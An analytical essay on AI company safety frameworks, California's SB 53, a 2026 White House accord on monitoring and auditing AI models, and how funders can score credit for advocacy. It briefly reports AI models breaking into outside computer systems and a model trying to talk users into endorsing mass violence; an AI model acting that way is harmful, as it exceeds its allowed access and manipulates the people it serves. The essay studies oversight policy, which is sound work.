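The way California enforces the law adds to this effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can easily prove that a company missed a date, but it is very hard to prove that it failed to take "appropriate" security measures. Precise promises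 therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, even though they are more useful. The watchdog could allege that OpenAI broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI's framework was specific enough to argue about.

The law sets some limits on how far a company can retreat. The company's framework has to address every topic on the state's list, and the company has to publicly explain any material change to it. The company also can't make materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a company that writes a weak framework, follows it and describes it honestly has met its obligations.

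Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published weeks before the law took effect. It still describes the RSP as voluntary. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, the attorney general can enforce that document but probably can't fine Anthropic for breaking a commitment it made only in the RSP. The RSP still contained the general pause commitment when the law took effect, and Anthropic dropped it eight weeks later.

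There is a reasonable case for having two documents. The law covers much smaller disasters than the RSP does, so a single document would have to serve two purposes. Keeping them separate may also help the RSP stay ambitious, because Anthropic's lawyers would probably want to remove its more demanding goals if every sentence in it could lead to a fine.

The drawback is that the law then enforces only the promises a company has chosen to put in its legal document. METR and Karnofsky had hoped that governments would make voluntary commitments binding. If a company keeps two documents, its more demanding commitments can stay voluntary indefinitely. OpenAI also has two separate documents, the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework. No court appears to have decided how far a company can separate its legal duties from its public promises in this way.

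The new rules have also influenced the voluntary documents. Anthropic says that the "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap borrow from the transparency approach it had supported for legislation. Williams and Freund note that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies have to give the authorities under SB 53 and the EU Code. So part of what Anthropic added to the RSP in 2026 was close to what the law was going to require anyway, although it publishes more of this information than it has to.

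### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no equivalent of SB 53. Its main response to a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI in general. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord on 29 September 2026.

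The Accord asks for four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
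- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

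The companies will thus hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the audits. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also appears free to choose its own auditor.

The Accord has some connection to the frameworks. All six signatories had already published one, the dangers the Accord lists are among those that frameworks cover most often, and it addresses internal audit, which was one of the weak points that SaferAI found. But none of its four layers includes a capability threshold or requires a company to publish or follow a framework. A company could sign without having a framework, or meet every deadline without changing the one it has. The Accord is therefore better understood as another voluntary measure than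 as a step from the frameworks towards law.

It could still lead to law later, as advocates hoped the frameworks would. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. If six companies have working outside auditors by 2028, a legislature could require audits with less resistance than California met in 2025, and if Karnofsky's reasoning is right, it would be more likely to try.

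The people involved disagree about whether the Accord is meant to lead to binding rules. Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The title of an October AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), suggests that the body overseeing the Accord is also meant to hold regulation back.

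### A floor for the law, or a substitute for it

Karnofsky hoped that company policies would set a minimum for regulation, while his critics feared that governments would settle for weaker rules than they could have secured.

California's record mostly supports Karnofsky. Wiener began with the stricter of his two bills, about five months after the first RSP, and got it through the legislature, which suggests that the frameworks had not satisfied lawmakers. He turned to codifying what companies already did only after Newsom vetoed that bill. The frameworks then gave him a fallback, in wording that companies had already accepted and could not easily call unworkable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed.

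A critic could reply that the frameworks also made it easier for lawmakers to go no further than requiring companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. Once that was an established form of AI safety policy, a governor under pressure from industry could sign such a law and say he had acted. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. Without the frameworks, he might have had to choose between a stronger bill and no bill. But he had faced nearly that choice with SB 1047, and he vetoed the bill.

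Companies have sometimes cited voluntary arrangements to argue against further legal duties. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's aim of avoiding conflicting rules was legitimate, but its proposal would also have let a company satisfy a state law by entering a voluntary agreement, the kind of substitution the critics had warned about.

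The critics' case looks stronger in Washington. After the worst run of safety failures so far, the federal government asked AI companies for promises, and Basu describes the Accord as formalising self-regulation as the official response. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies had spent three years showing that they would write safety documents if asked, which made this response easier to defend.

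But the administration was already reluctant to regulate before the Accord existed. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead (Fortune, 2026). The draft proposed a 90-day window for the government to examine new models. According to PPC Land, the version he signed in June cut this to 30 days after industry pushback. An administration that found even a 90-day window too burdensome would probably not have passed a strict safety law without the frameworks or the Accord. The Accord could only have displaced a law that was likely to pass, and there is little sign of one.

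The loss may have been greater in 2023, when political interest was high and governments had not yet decided what AI regulation should look like. This can't be tested directly, but stricter proposals later failed in California and New York for reasons that don't depend on the frameworks, such as industry opposition and governors' fear of driving companies away. That makes large-scale displacement in 2023 less likely too, but doesn't rule it out.

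Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment could affect later laws in either direction. Karnofsky suggests that regulators might conclude that companies' statements about what safety requires mean little, since the companies don't plan to act on them. They might also conclude that Anthropic has admitted it cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

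The frameworks' legal legacy in the United States is also insecure. In March 2026 the White House proposed that federal law should override state AI laws. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed something similar, large developers nationwide would have to disclose risks, but California and New York might be unable to enforce their own versions or add anything stronger.

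## How much credit can advocates and funders claim, and what did the effort cost?

Safety frameworks probably led Anthropic to adopt stronger biological safeguards, and they gave California's legislators wording to borrow. A funder can take credit for these effects only if the frameworks would have been weaker, come later or not existed without the people it supported. It also has to account for the effort's downsides, including what those people and that money could have achieved elsewhere.

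### Why everyone can claim the result

In 2023, METR and Holden Karnofsky were pitching frameworks to companies, Britain was preparing a summit, legislators were considering rules, and some of the companies' own staff feared what their models might do. When causes combine like this, the shares of counterfactual credit may not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a company will publish a framework only if an advocate supplies a workable template and a government also asks for a framework. Each can truthfully claim the whole result, so a funder adding up their claims would get 200 per cent. If both acted but either would have been enough, taking one away changes nothing, so neither can claim any credit and the total is zero.

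The claims may also be inaccurate, because advocates want their next grant, companies would rather look principled than pressured, and governments want their summits to have mattered. Anthropic's statement that it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies is also a claim for credit.

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and climate legislation. Both were well-funded and used similar strategies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck. An evaluator who studied only the health campaign would have praised tactics that failed in the climate campaign.

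In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt concluded that a single advocacy project is almost impossible to evaluate. They advised funders to judge whole portfolios and organisations over many years, and to rely on evaluators who know the people and the politics well. In *A shield not a sword*, Firetail's later interview with both men, Teles said that a group with a terrible strategy may still pass a bill through good luck, which is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

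Teles and Schmitt's approach is awkward to apply to AI safety because it depends partly on asking people in a field whose work mattered. They warn that competitors for funding judge each other too harshly, while people with close personal ties judge each other too generously. Many of the people who know most about the first safety frameworks compete for the same grants and are also friends, former colleagues or relatives.

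### Two ways to test a claim of credit

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event. The investigator lists rival explanations and works out what evidence each would have left behind. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, describes four kinds of test:

- **Straw in the wind:** the evidence fits the explanation but also fits others, so it gives only weak support.
- **Hoop:** the explanation has to pass this test to survive. A cause must come before its effect, for example. Passing doesn't prove the explanation, but failing eliminates it.
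- **Smoking gun:** the evidence strongly supports the explanation, though its absence would not rule the explanation out.
- **Doubly definitive:** the evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Evaluators rarely find anything this good.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group considers process tracing well suited to evaluating advocacy, where experiments and measurement are difficult, but warns that it is not a "silver bullet".

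Mayne's *Contribution Analysis* (2008) describes a method that starts from a theory of change, the chain of results a programme is expected to produce. The evaluator gathers evidence for each link, looks for more evidence on the weakest ones, and investigates what else could have produced the result. This can support a reasonable conclusion that the programme made a difference, but it doesn't show what percentage of the result the programme caused. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide to evaluating advocacy, warns that the method is unsuitable for questions about return on investment. A funder that wants to know what it got per dollar will therefore have to estimate it by judgement.

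Mayne also describes a minimal version, in which the evaluator checks only that the programme delivered its product and relies on the theory for the rest. He thinks this is reasonable for vaccination, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccines produce immunity. Counting published frameworks is similarly minimal, but no earlier programme has shown that frameworks produce safety.

### Anthropic in September 2023

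Advocates have the strongest claim to credit for the first RSP. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework and thanked it for help with tests of models' ability to act autonomously.

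These acknowledgements show that the advocates' work came before Anthropic's policy, even though METR published its own post on RSPs afterward. The advocates' explanation therefore passes the hoop test. The acknowledgements are also close to a smoking gun for the advocates' influence on the design, since a company has little reason to invent an outside origin for its own policy. Anthropic did have some reason to be generous with credit, though, because the link to an independent nonprofit made its policy look more credible.

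It is less clear that Anthropic would have published nothing without them. Anthropic cited emerging government policy in the same sentence that credited Christiano and ARC Evals. The British government was promoting an idea it called responsible capability scaling. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic agreed that such a protocol was key to managing the risks and wrote that "this motivated" the publication of the RSP. "This" could refer to the government's advocacy or to Anthropic's own opinion, so it is unclear whom Anthropic was crediting. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to be polite to the British government, which was hosting the coming summit.

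It is also unclear whether the advocates were outsiders. Christiano was one of the five initial trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a commenter pointed out under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president. These ties make the counterfactual hard even to describe, because an Anthropic that had never heard from Christiano or Karnofsky would have differed in other ways too.

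Most likely, the advocates shaped much of the policy and made it happen sooner, but Anthropic would eventually have written some rules about dangerous abilities on its own. Early drafts would help to test this. The advocates would deserve much less credit if Anthropic had already linked test results to pauses before it talked to ARC Evals, and more if the earliest draft came from ARC Evals.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

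OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days after Anthropic's RSP, and the timing has at least three possible explanations. METR had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, so its staff could have proposed the idea to the company directly. OpenAI might have wanted to match a rival. Or it might have been responding to governments, since the British summit took place between the two publications and companies could expect regulation to follow. All three explanations predict a document from OpenAI in late 2023, so its appearance then is only weak evidence for each of them.

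Anthropic limited the RSP to the most extreme risks and left misinformation to its other work, while OpenAI included persuasion as one of the main risk categories in its framework. OpenAI therefore did not simply copy Anthropic's list, although it could have copied the general idea.

The imitation explanation must also pass a hoop test: OpenAI must have started its framework after learning what Anthropic was planning. Publication dates can't show whether it did. If OpenAI was already drafting a framework in the summer of 2023, rivalry can't explain why it began, though it might explain why it finished by December. A memo from that autumn that proposed a framework and pointed to Anthropic's would be smoking-gun evidence of imitation. An earlier memo about a meeting with METR would favour advocacy as the explanation.

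Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and in the same month as the Seoul summit. A company that was only trying to keep up with Anthropic would probably have moved faster, so the date suggests that the summit played a part. But a company that had been working on a framework for other reasons might also release it just before a summit to get the most attention. Neither company appears to have published an account of why it wrote its framework, so advocates can reasonably claim to have contributed to both frameworks, but not to have caused them.

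### The companies that published around the Paris deadline

Governments have the best claim to credit for the next group, which tripled the number of published frameworks by December 2025. The Midas Project's findings imply that at least eight of the original sixteen signatories had published something by 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. xAI, which published only a draft in time, very much appears to have been responding to the deadline.

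Fear of new American regulation is a weaker explanation. Berger reported less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and a better organised lobby against it. The French hosts then renamed the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and sidelined safety. If the threat of regulation had been the main cause, companies should have lost interest as it receded, but more of them published frameworks. The exception is Europe, where companies had a reason to prepare for the coming Code of Practice.

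Signing may not be why only signatories published frameworks, because the companies most willing to write one were also the most likely to sign. A better test would compare signers with non-signers among the companies that were undecided before Seoul. Internal messages showing who asked for the framework, and what they feared would happen if it was late, would be better evidence still.

For the most part, advocates could influence these companies only indirectly. Mayne distinguishes between results a programme controls, those it influences directly and those it influences only indirectly. METR controlled the text of its own model policy and directly influenced the companies it advised. Any influence it had on Naver or NVIDIA probably went through the governments that wrote the Seoul commitments, which resemble METR's model policy in their thresholds, safeguards and readiness to stop. British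 officials could have taken these ideas from METR, from Anthropic's policy or from their own work on "Responsible Capability Scaling". Drafts of the Seoul text would show which source they used, and so how much credit advocates can claim for the later adoption.

The advocates may not want credit for every framework. In an example about agricultural research, Mayne lists the risk that organisations will adopt new practices only partially, to show donors that they are interested. Cohere's framework, which focuses on everyday business harms, could be a similar partial adoption, made to show interest at a summit.

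### Advocates' credit and funders' credit

A funder can't automatically claim credit for its grantees' work, because they might have done it without the grant. Open Philanthropy's clearest link to the first frameworks is Karnofsky, who gave up running it to work on AI risk and so might well have done the work anyway. Little traceable grant money went into the 2023 campaign. On the public evidence, any funder's share of the credit for the 2023 adoptions is smaller than the advocates' share and depends more on Karnofsky's time than on grants.

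Later grants were larger, but it is hard to tell how much of the money was related to frameworks. In late 2024, a LessWrong user spent a few hours sorting the technical safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database and found that 68 per cent of the money recorded for that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. By this count, its spending on other technical safety work had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022. The user classified most grants by name alone, and an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the database was missing some grants and that the year had two months left. Open Philanthropy's own figures came out later.

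| Figure for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $28 million | Technical safety grants in the public database by about November; 68 per cent of it, or $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks |
| Roughly $25 million | Berger's figure for better tests of what AI agents can do |
| Roughly $50 million | Berger's total for technical safety research, published in March 2025 |
| $46 million | Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety, published in March 2026 |

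If the $25 million and the $46 million cover the same budget, tests of AI agents took about 54 per cent of it. But neither the LessWrong figure nor the funder's total measures spending on frameworks. The total also includes research on alignment and on how models work inside, and tests have uses that don't depend on any company's promises. The staff member who replied on LessWrong argued that people might put more effort into safeguards if they were shown what models can do and how quickly models are improving.

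The figures also leave out money that did go towards frameworks. Berger gives no amount for the work on industry self-governance, which belongs to a separate governance and policy team and isn't part of the technical total. The companies paid the staff who wrote the frameworks and built the safeguards, which was probably the largest expense.

Not every dollar spent on tests displaced other spending. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this spending, and that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Berger later said that the organisation had spent too slowly. When a funder has money left over, a grant displaces other work mainly by taking up staff time. The constraint has since eased, and Coefficient Giving raised its technical safety spending to $157 million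 in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

### The dispute over wasted effort

Oliver Habryka thinks the main downside of the effort was that people did not do other work. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described a choice that people worried about AI had faced about three years earlier. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to push for limits on the computing power companies could use for training. Another group wanted to win conditional commitments first, since policymakers who weren't yet worried might still agree to act if certain dangers appeared.

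Habryka guessed that around 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had gone into the second plan. Some went to METR and Apollo, whose evaluations were meant to show when a danger had appeared, and some to people at companies and in government who worked on how to respond. He called this "a huge waste of resources", arguing that the evaluations had not produced clear thresholds and that almost nobody had agreed to conditions under which they would stop. One commenter who had previously disagreed with him wrote that his view of RSPs had aged better than their own.

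The 60 per cent was a rough guess, and it seems to exclude safety staff at the AI companies. Habryka believed that Anthropic alone employed almost half of the field's safety talent, and he first said that most of its safety work in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around the RSP. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound "remotely right", because a lot of the work organised under the RSP would have made sense without it. Habryka then accepted that he had overstated the point, and put the RSP's share at 15 to 20 per cent of the work at Anthropic. If that range applies to half the field and 60 per cent to the other half, the overall share is about 40 per cent, which is still a lot but less than half.

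The estimate also depends on whether all work on evaluations counts as part of the plan. Karnofsky said it doesn't, because the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments, attracted more resources at nearly every point, and had other benefits. Habryka agreed that METR's interest in evaluations came first. But he had assessed METR and Apollo for grants and talked to people considering jobs there, and he remembered RSPs as central to the case for both. The two accounts are compatible if evaluations began as research and then grew quickly because of RSPs. Grant applications and job advertisements from 2023 and 2024 would show how often people cited RSPs as a reason for the work.

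Another commenter thought that METR and Apollo had both moved away from this strategy at least a year before the argument. Some of what they built has outlasted the strategy. For instance, METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are useful to outsiders even though Anthropic no longer has a general pause commitment.

Beth Barnes, who heads METR, disputed the claim about talent. She wrote that only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed more than a dozen who had been involved in the field for years as students, grantmakers or organisers. Barnes checked the names and replied that few of them had held full-time technical jobs, though she conceded that an earlier wording of her claim had been too strong. She then named about thirty experienced safety researchers who worked at Anthropic.

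Barnes and Habryka were partly counting different people. Barnes counted technical researchers because METR mostly hires for technical roles, while Habryka thinks that generalists, founders and good communicators are scarcer and could do more. By his standard, METR may have hired people who would have made good advocates, though they might not have become advocates. In a separate comment, Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with frontier companies for staff, so some of its employees would probably have worked at one of those companies otherwise.

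### Whether direct advocacy needed more money

Karnofsky agreed that there had been much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and that some of the founding hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice contain significant parts of the RSP approach, while he saw no progress on laws designed to slow AI down. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one when the original RSP implied it should happen, because the earlier pause would have avoided almost no risk and researchers would have lost useful time with more capable models.

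Habryka answered that he had meant gradually slowing the industry, never a sudden pause in 2023. His examples were liability for harm, taxes on AI chips, extensive audits and a moratorium on new data centres. He said SB 1047, with its liability rules, had come closest to success without relying on evaluations. Karnofsky objected to this comparison too, because it set one specific proposal (RSPs and the laws based on them) against every policy that might slow AI.

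Which side has achieved more depends on how one measures success. SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't, so Karnofsky's side has achieved more in legislation. Habryka would measure success by how much a law slows the growth of AI's abilities, and by that measure neither side had achieved much. One early proponent of RSPs wrote in the same discussion that people should now put less weight on the original plan, because it relied on company policies turning into regulation, which had become "extremely unlikely".

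None of this shows directly whether more money for policy advocacy would have helped. Habryka argues that people working on AI policy in 2024 and 2025 mostly did not tell policymakers plainly that AI could cause human extinction. He says that almost every policymaker he has seen think seriously about the subject concludes that nobody should build superintelligence. Another commenter proposed a public awareness fund that would measure how many people each project reached and use surveys to find how many changed their minds. The commenter thought the fund could easily spend millions, in which case it could have used some of the money that technical grantmakers could not find good projects for.

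Spending more might also have provoked more opposition. Berger wrote that the original version of California's first bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents of AI safety regulation. A larger campaign for a tougher bill could have mobilised others.

The failure of direct advocacy up to early 2026 is weak evidence that it was a bad investment. Teles and Schmitt point out that most campaigns fail, and that a cause can lie dormant for decades before conditions suddenly change. In the Firetail interview, Teles compared advocacy to playing Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and hoping the gun will fire. The advocate has to load the bullet, but chance mostly decides when the gun fires.

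For AI, one such moment came in the summer of 2026, when models broke into outside computer systems. The White House responded with an accord on monitoring and audits, which was much closer to the evaluation organisations' work than to liability or limits on computing power. Officials may have chosen these measures because the companies would accept them, or because nobody had done the preparatory work for anything stronger. Only the second explanation would support the view that direct advocacy needed more money.

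Teles and Schmitt would have advised funders to fund both plans, because nobody could know in advance which would work. Coefficient Giving says it spreads its AI funding across different approaches. But it has not published how much it spent on company commitments and how much on direct advocacy, so outsiders can't tell whether the split was as uneven as Habryka believes.

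## How should a funder score adoption?

Coefficient Giving also funds campaigns for cage-free eggs, where outsiders can tell whether companies keep their commitments far more easily than they can in AI. A food company promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, and when that year arrives, campaigners check whether it has stopped.

### How campaigners track cage-free pledges

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups and one of Coefficient Giving's grantees, checks whether companies keep their cage-free pledges. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges with deadlines in 2024 or earlier, up from 89 per cent the year before. The alliance also publishes an annual ranking that separates "Early Birds" from "Bad Eggs". The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance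 Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* openly presents the ranking as a risk to the laggards' reputations.

The 92 per cent covers only pledges that had already come due. According to Sustainable Food Business, thousands more were due by the end of 2025. The alliance uses a softer test for companies with worldwide pledges, and Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* reports that it judged 82 per cent of them to be making good progress. The main figure is also a share of pledges, so it doesn't reflect how many hens each pledge covers. If nine small restaurant chains keep their pledges and a supermarket that buys half the eggs doesn't, the fulfilment rate is 90 per cent, but half the eggs still come from cages.

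Campaigners' share of the credit is uncertain here too. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a rise in pledges doesn't prove campaigners caused it, because the European Union banned barren cages from 2012 and several American states have passed their own laws. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of American laying hens are in cage-free housing, up from 10 per cent a decade ago, and that eleven states have such laws. Some companies would have switched to obey the law even without a pledge.

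Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to publish a discount rate for pledges companies haven't yet fulfilled. In its November 2025 newsletter, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it listed the 92 per cent figure among its grantees' results. In the 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving says its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, largely through corporate commitments. It projects another 10 billion over the next decade, but only if the reforms stay in place.

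A funder that wants an explicit discount could count a fulfilled pledge in full and an overdue one as zero. It could count one that isn't due yet at somewhat less than 92 per cent, since the companies that chose early deadlines may have been the keenest. It would then subtract a share for companies that the law would have forced to change anyway.

In an early grant, Open Philanthropy worried about the quality of companies' promises as well as their number. It recommended $500,000 for Global Animal Partnership, which certifies farms, partly because it believed some companies were adopting "hollow" standards to deflect pressure for stricter ones. About a fifth of the money was for an internal auditor and related oversight, including "shadow audits" of the outside firms that inspected the farms. Even so, Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how much the scheme had improved animals' conditions rather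 than just certifying farms that were already good.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried promises without deadlines or outside checks. In October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation, its trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. They also assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

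In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 plants had to file with the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its line of business.

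Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is stronger evidence that the programme did not help members improve than that it slowed their improvement.

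Over the same years the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A funder of Responsible Care that looked only at that figure would have claimed a major success, but the comparison with non-members removes most of the support for that claim. The programme may still deserve some credit. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had stayed out. They also caution that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and that this is a single case.

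They contrast it with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body had a much better record, according to earlier research by Joseph Rees. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. A government regulator could also punish anyone who cheated. The industry body twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

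### What AI frameworks lack

| What helps a promise hold | Cage-free pledges | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible compliance | Mostly, through company reports and annual checks | Emissions, from government data; little else | Publication and public products; little of what happens inside |
| A date | A public deadline | None | A deadline for publishing; most safeguards wait for a capability threshold |
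| A penalty | Public shaming, and the law in some places | Expulsion, in theory | Public shaming; fines of up to $1 million in California |
| Persistent campaigners | 84 groups | Environmental groups, though membership made companies look alike | A few graders and watchdogs |

AI has persistent critics and, since 2026, some legal penalties. The larger gaps are in visible compliance and fixed deadlines. A company that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 and hasn't switched by 2026 is plainly late. But a promise to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a threshold comes due only when someone, usually the company itself, decides that the model has reached it.

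No public body collects data on AI comparable to the chemical plants' emissions reports, either. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is now one of them.

The 92 per cent rate for cage-free pledges would be a poor guide to how often AI companies will keep their hardest promises. Cage-free eggs cost more, but a supermarket that switches to them stays in business, and its rivals are usually switching too. An AI company that stops training may lose its lead. Its record on easier promises, such as publishing a report, is also weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise to stop.

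### A scoring rule

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It separates judgements that a single verdict of "success" would run together:

**Value = a × (k × r + b + g − h)**

- *a* is counterfactual credit, from 0 to 1.
- *k* is the chance that the company obeys the promise when obeying is costly.
- *r* is the benefit if it does.
- *b* is the benefit of safeguards already in place.
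- *g* is the benefit through law.
- *h* is the harm from false reassurance, for instance if legislators settle for a weaker law because they trust the promise.

The last four need a common unit. Setting r to 100 makes the others percentages of the value of a fully kept promise. Suppose a = 0.3, b = 10, g = 15 and h = 5.

| k | k × r | Sum inside the brackets | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 21 |
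| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 6 |

At k = 0.5, 15 of the grant's 21 points come from a promise that nobody has yet seen the company keep under pressure. The other 6 come from the safeguards and the law, and the grant earns those even at k = 0. Different assumptions about k roughly explain how people can look at the same framework and disagree about whether it was a success. If the company drops the promise altogether, a funder that assumed 0.5 loses 15 of its 21 points, while one that assumed 0.1 loses 3 of its 9.

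The score depends most on a and k. Halving a halves the score, and cutting k from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it by 12 points, whereas doubling b adds only 3 and doubling g adds 4.5. Harm matters less at these settings, but it can make the score negative if k is zero and h is above 25. Someone who thinks that frameworks used up the best chance of strong regulation in 2023 might put h at 40, and with k still at zero, the grant would score −4.5.

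A funder should also score companies one at a time, because a may be low where k is high. The company most likely to obey its framework may be one that already cared about safety and would have published a framework without any advocacy. Suppose one company has a = 0.1 and k = 0.5, and another has a = 0.6 and k = 0.1. Their scores are 7 and 18, which average 12.5. Averaging the inputs first gives a = 0.35 and k = 0.3, and a score of 17.5, which is 40 per cent too high.

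Using a single a is also a simplification, because advocates probably had more influence on the first frameworks than on the laws that followed. If their credit for the law were 0.1, the total at k = 0.5 would fall from 21 to 18. The funder also has to estimate the rule's inputs, and public evidence narrows some of them much more than others. There is some evidence about b and g for Anthropic and California, but very little about k anywhere.

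A grant with a positive score can still be a poor use of money, because the money might have done more elsewhere. Coefficient Giving says that it has historically tried to equalise the return on the last dollar across its funds, and that an opportunity should clear a bar for cost-effectiveness. Suppose the advocacy cost $2 million, and the next best use of the money would have produced 8 points per million. The advocacy was worth funding if k = 0.5, when it produced 10.5 points per million, but not if k = 0.1, when it produced 4.5. The two uses produce the same return when k is one third.

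Funders have alternatives to backing the adoption of safety frameworks. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth a little over $1 million in total. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research group that tests how readily models will manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That happened before the grant, so it is a reason to fund the group rather than a result of the funding. Still, the improvement was measured, and it didn't depend on Google keeping a promise later.

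### Rules for giving credit

A funder should write down its criteria before it makes the grant. "The company publishes a framework" is too easy to meet. A better criterion would name a safeguard, a date and an outsider who will check the safeguard. For example, it could require that, within a year of the framework's publication, independent testers given a set number of hours fail to find a jailbreak that works on most forbidden biology requests. Without such a criterion, staff can always find a reason afterwards to call the grant a success.

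The objection to setting criteria in advance is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to choose good ones. Anthropic redefined one of its thresholds three times in 2026. A funder that held its grantees to an obsolete test would reward the wrong work, and might steer them towards modest goals they were sure to reach. The funder can reduce this problem by allowing changes, keeping the original criteria on file, and reporting the score against both the original and revised versions. Open Philanthropy did part of this for the farm certification grant. It published its goals, planned a conversation every three to six months and promised a fuller evaluation near the end, but it set no numerical threshold for success.

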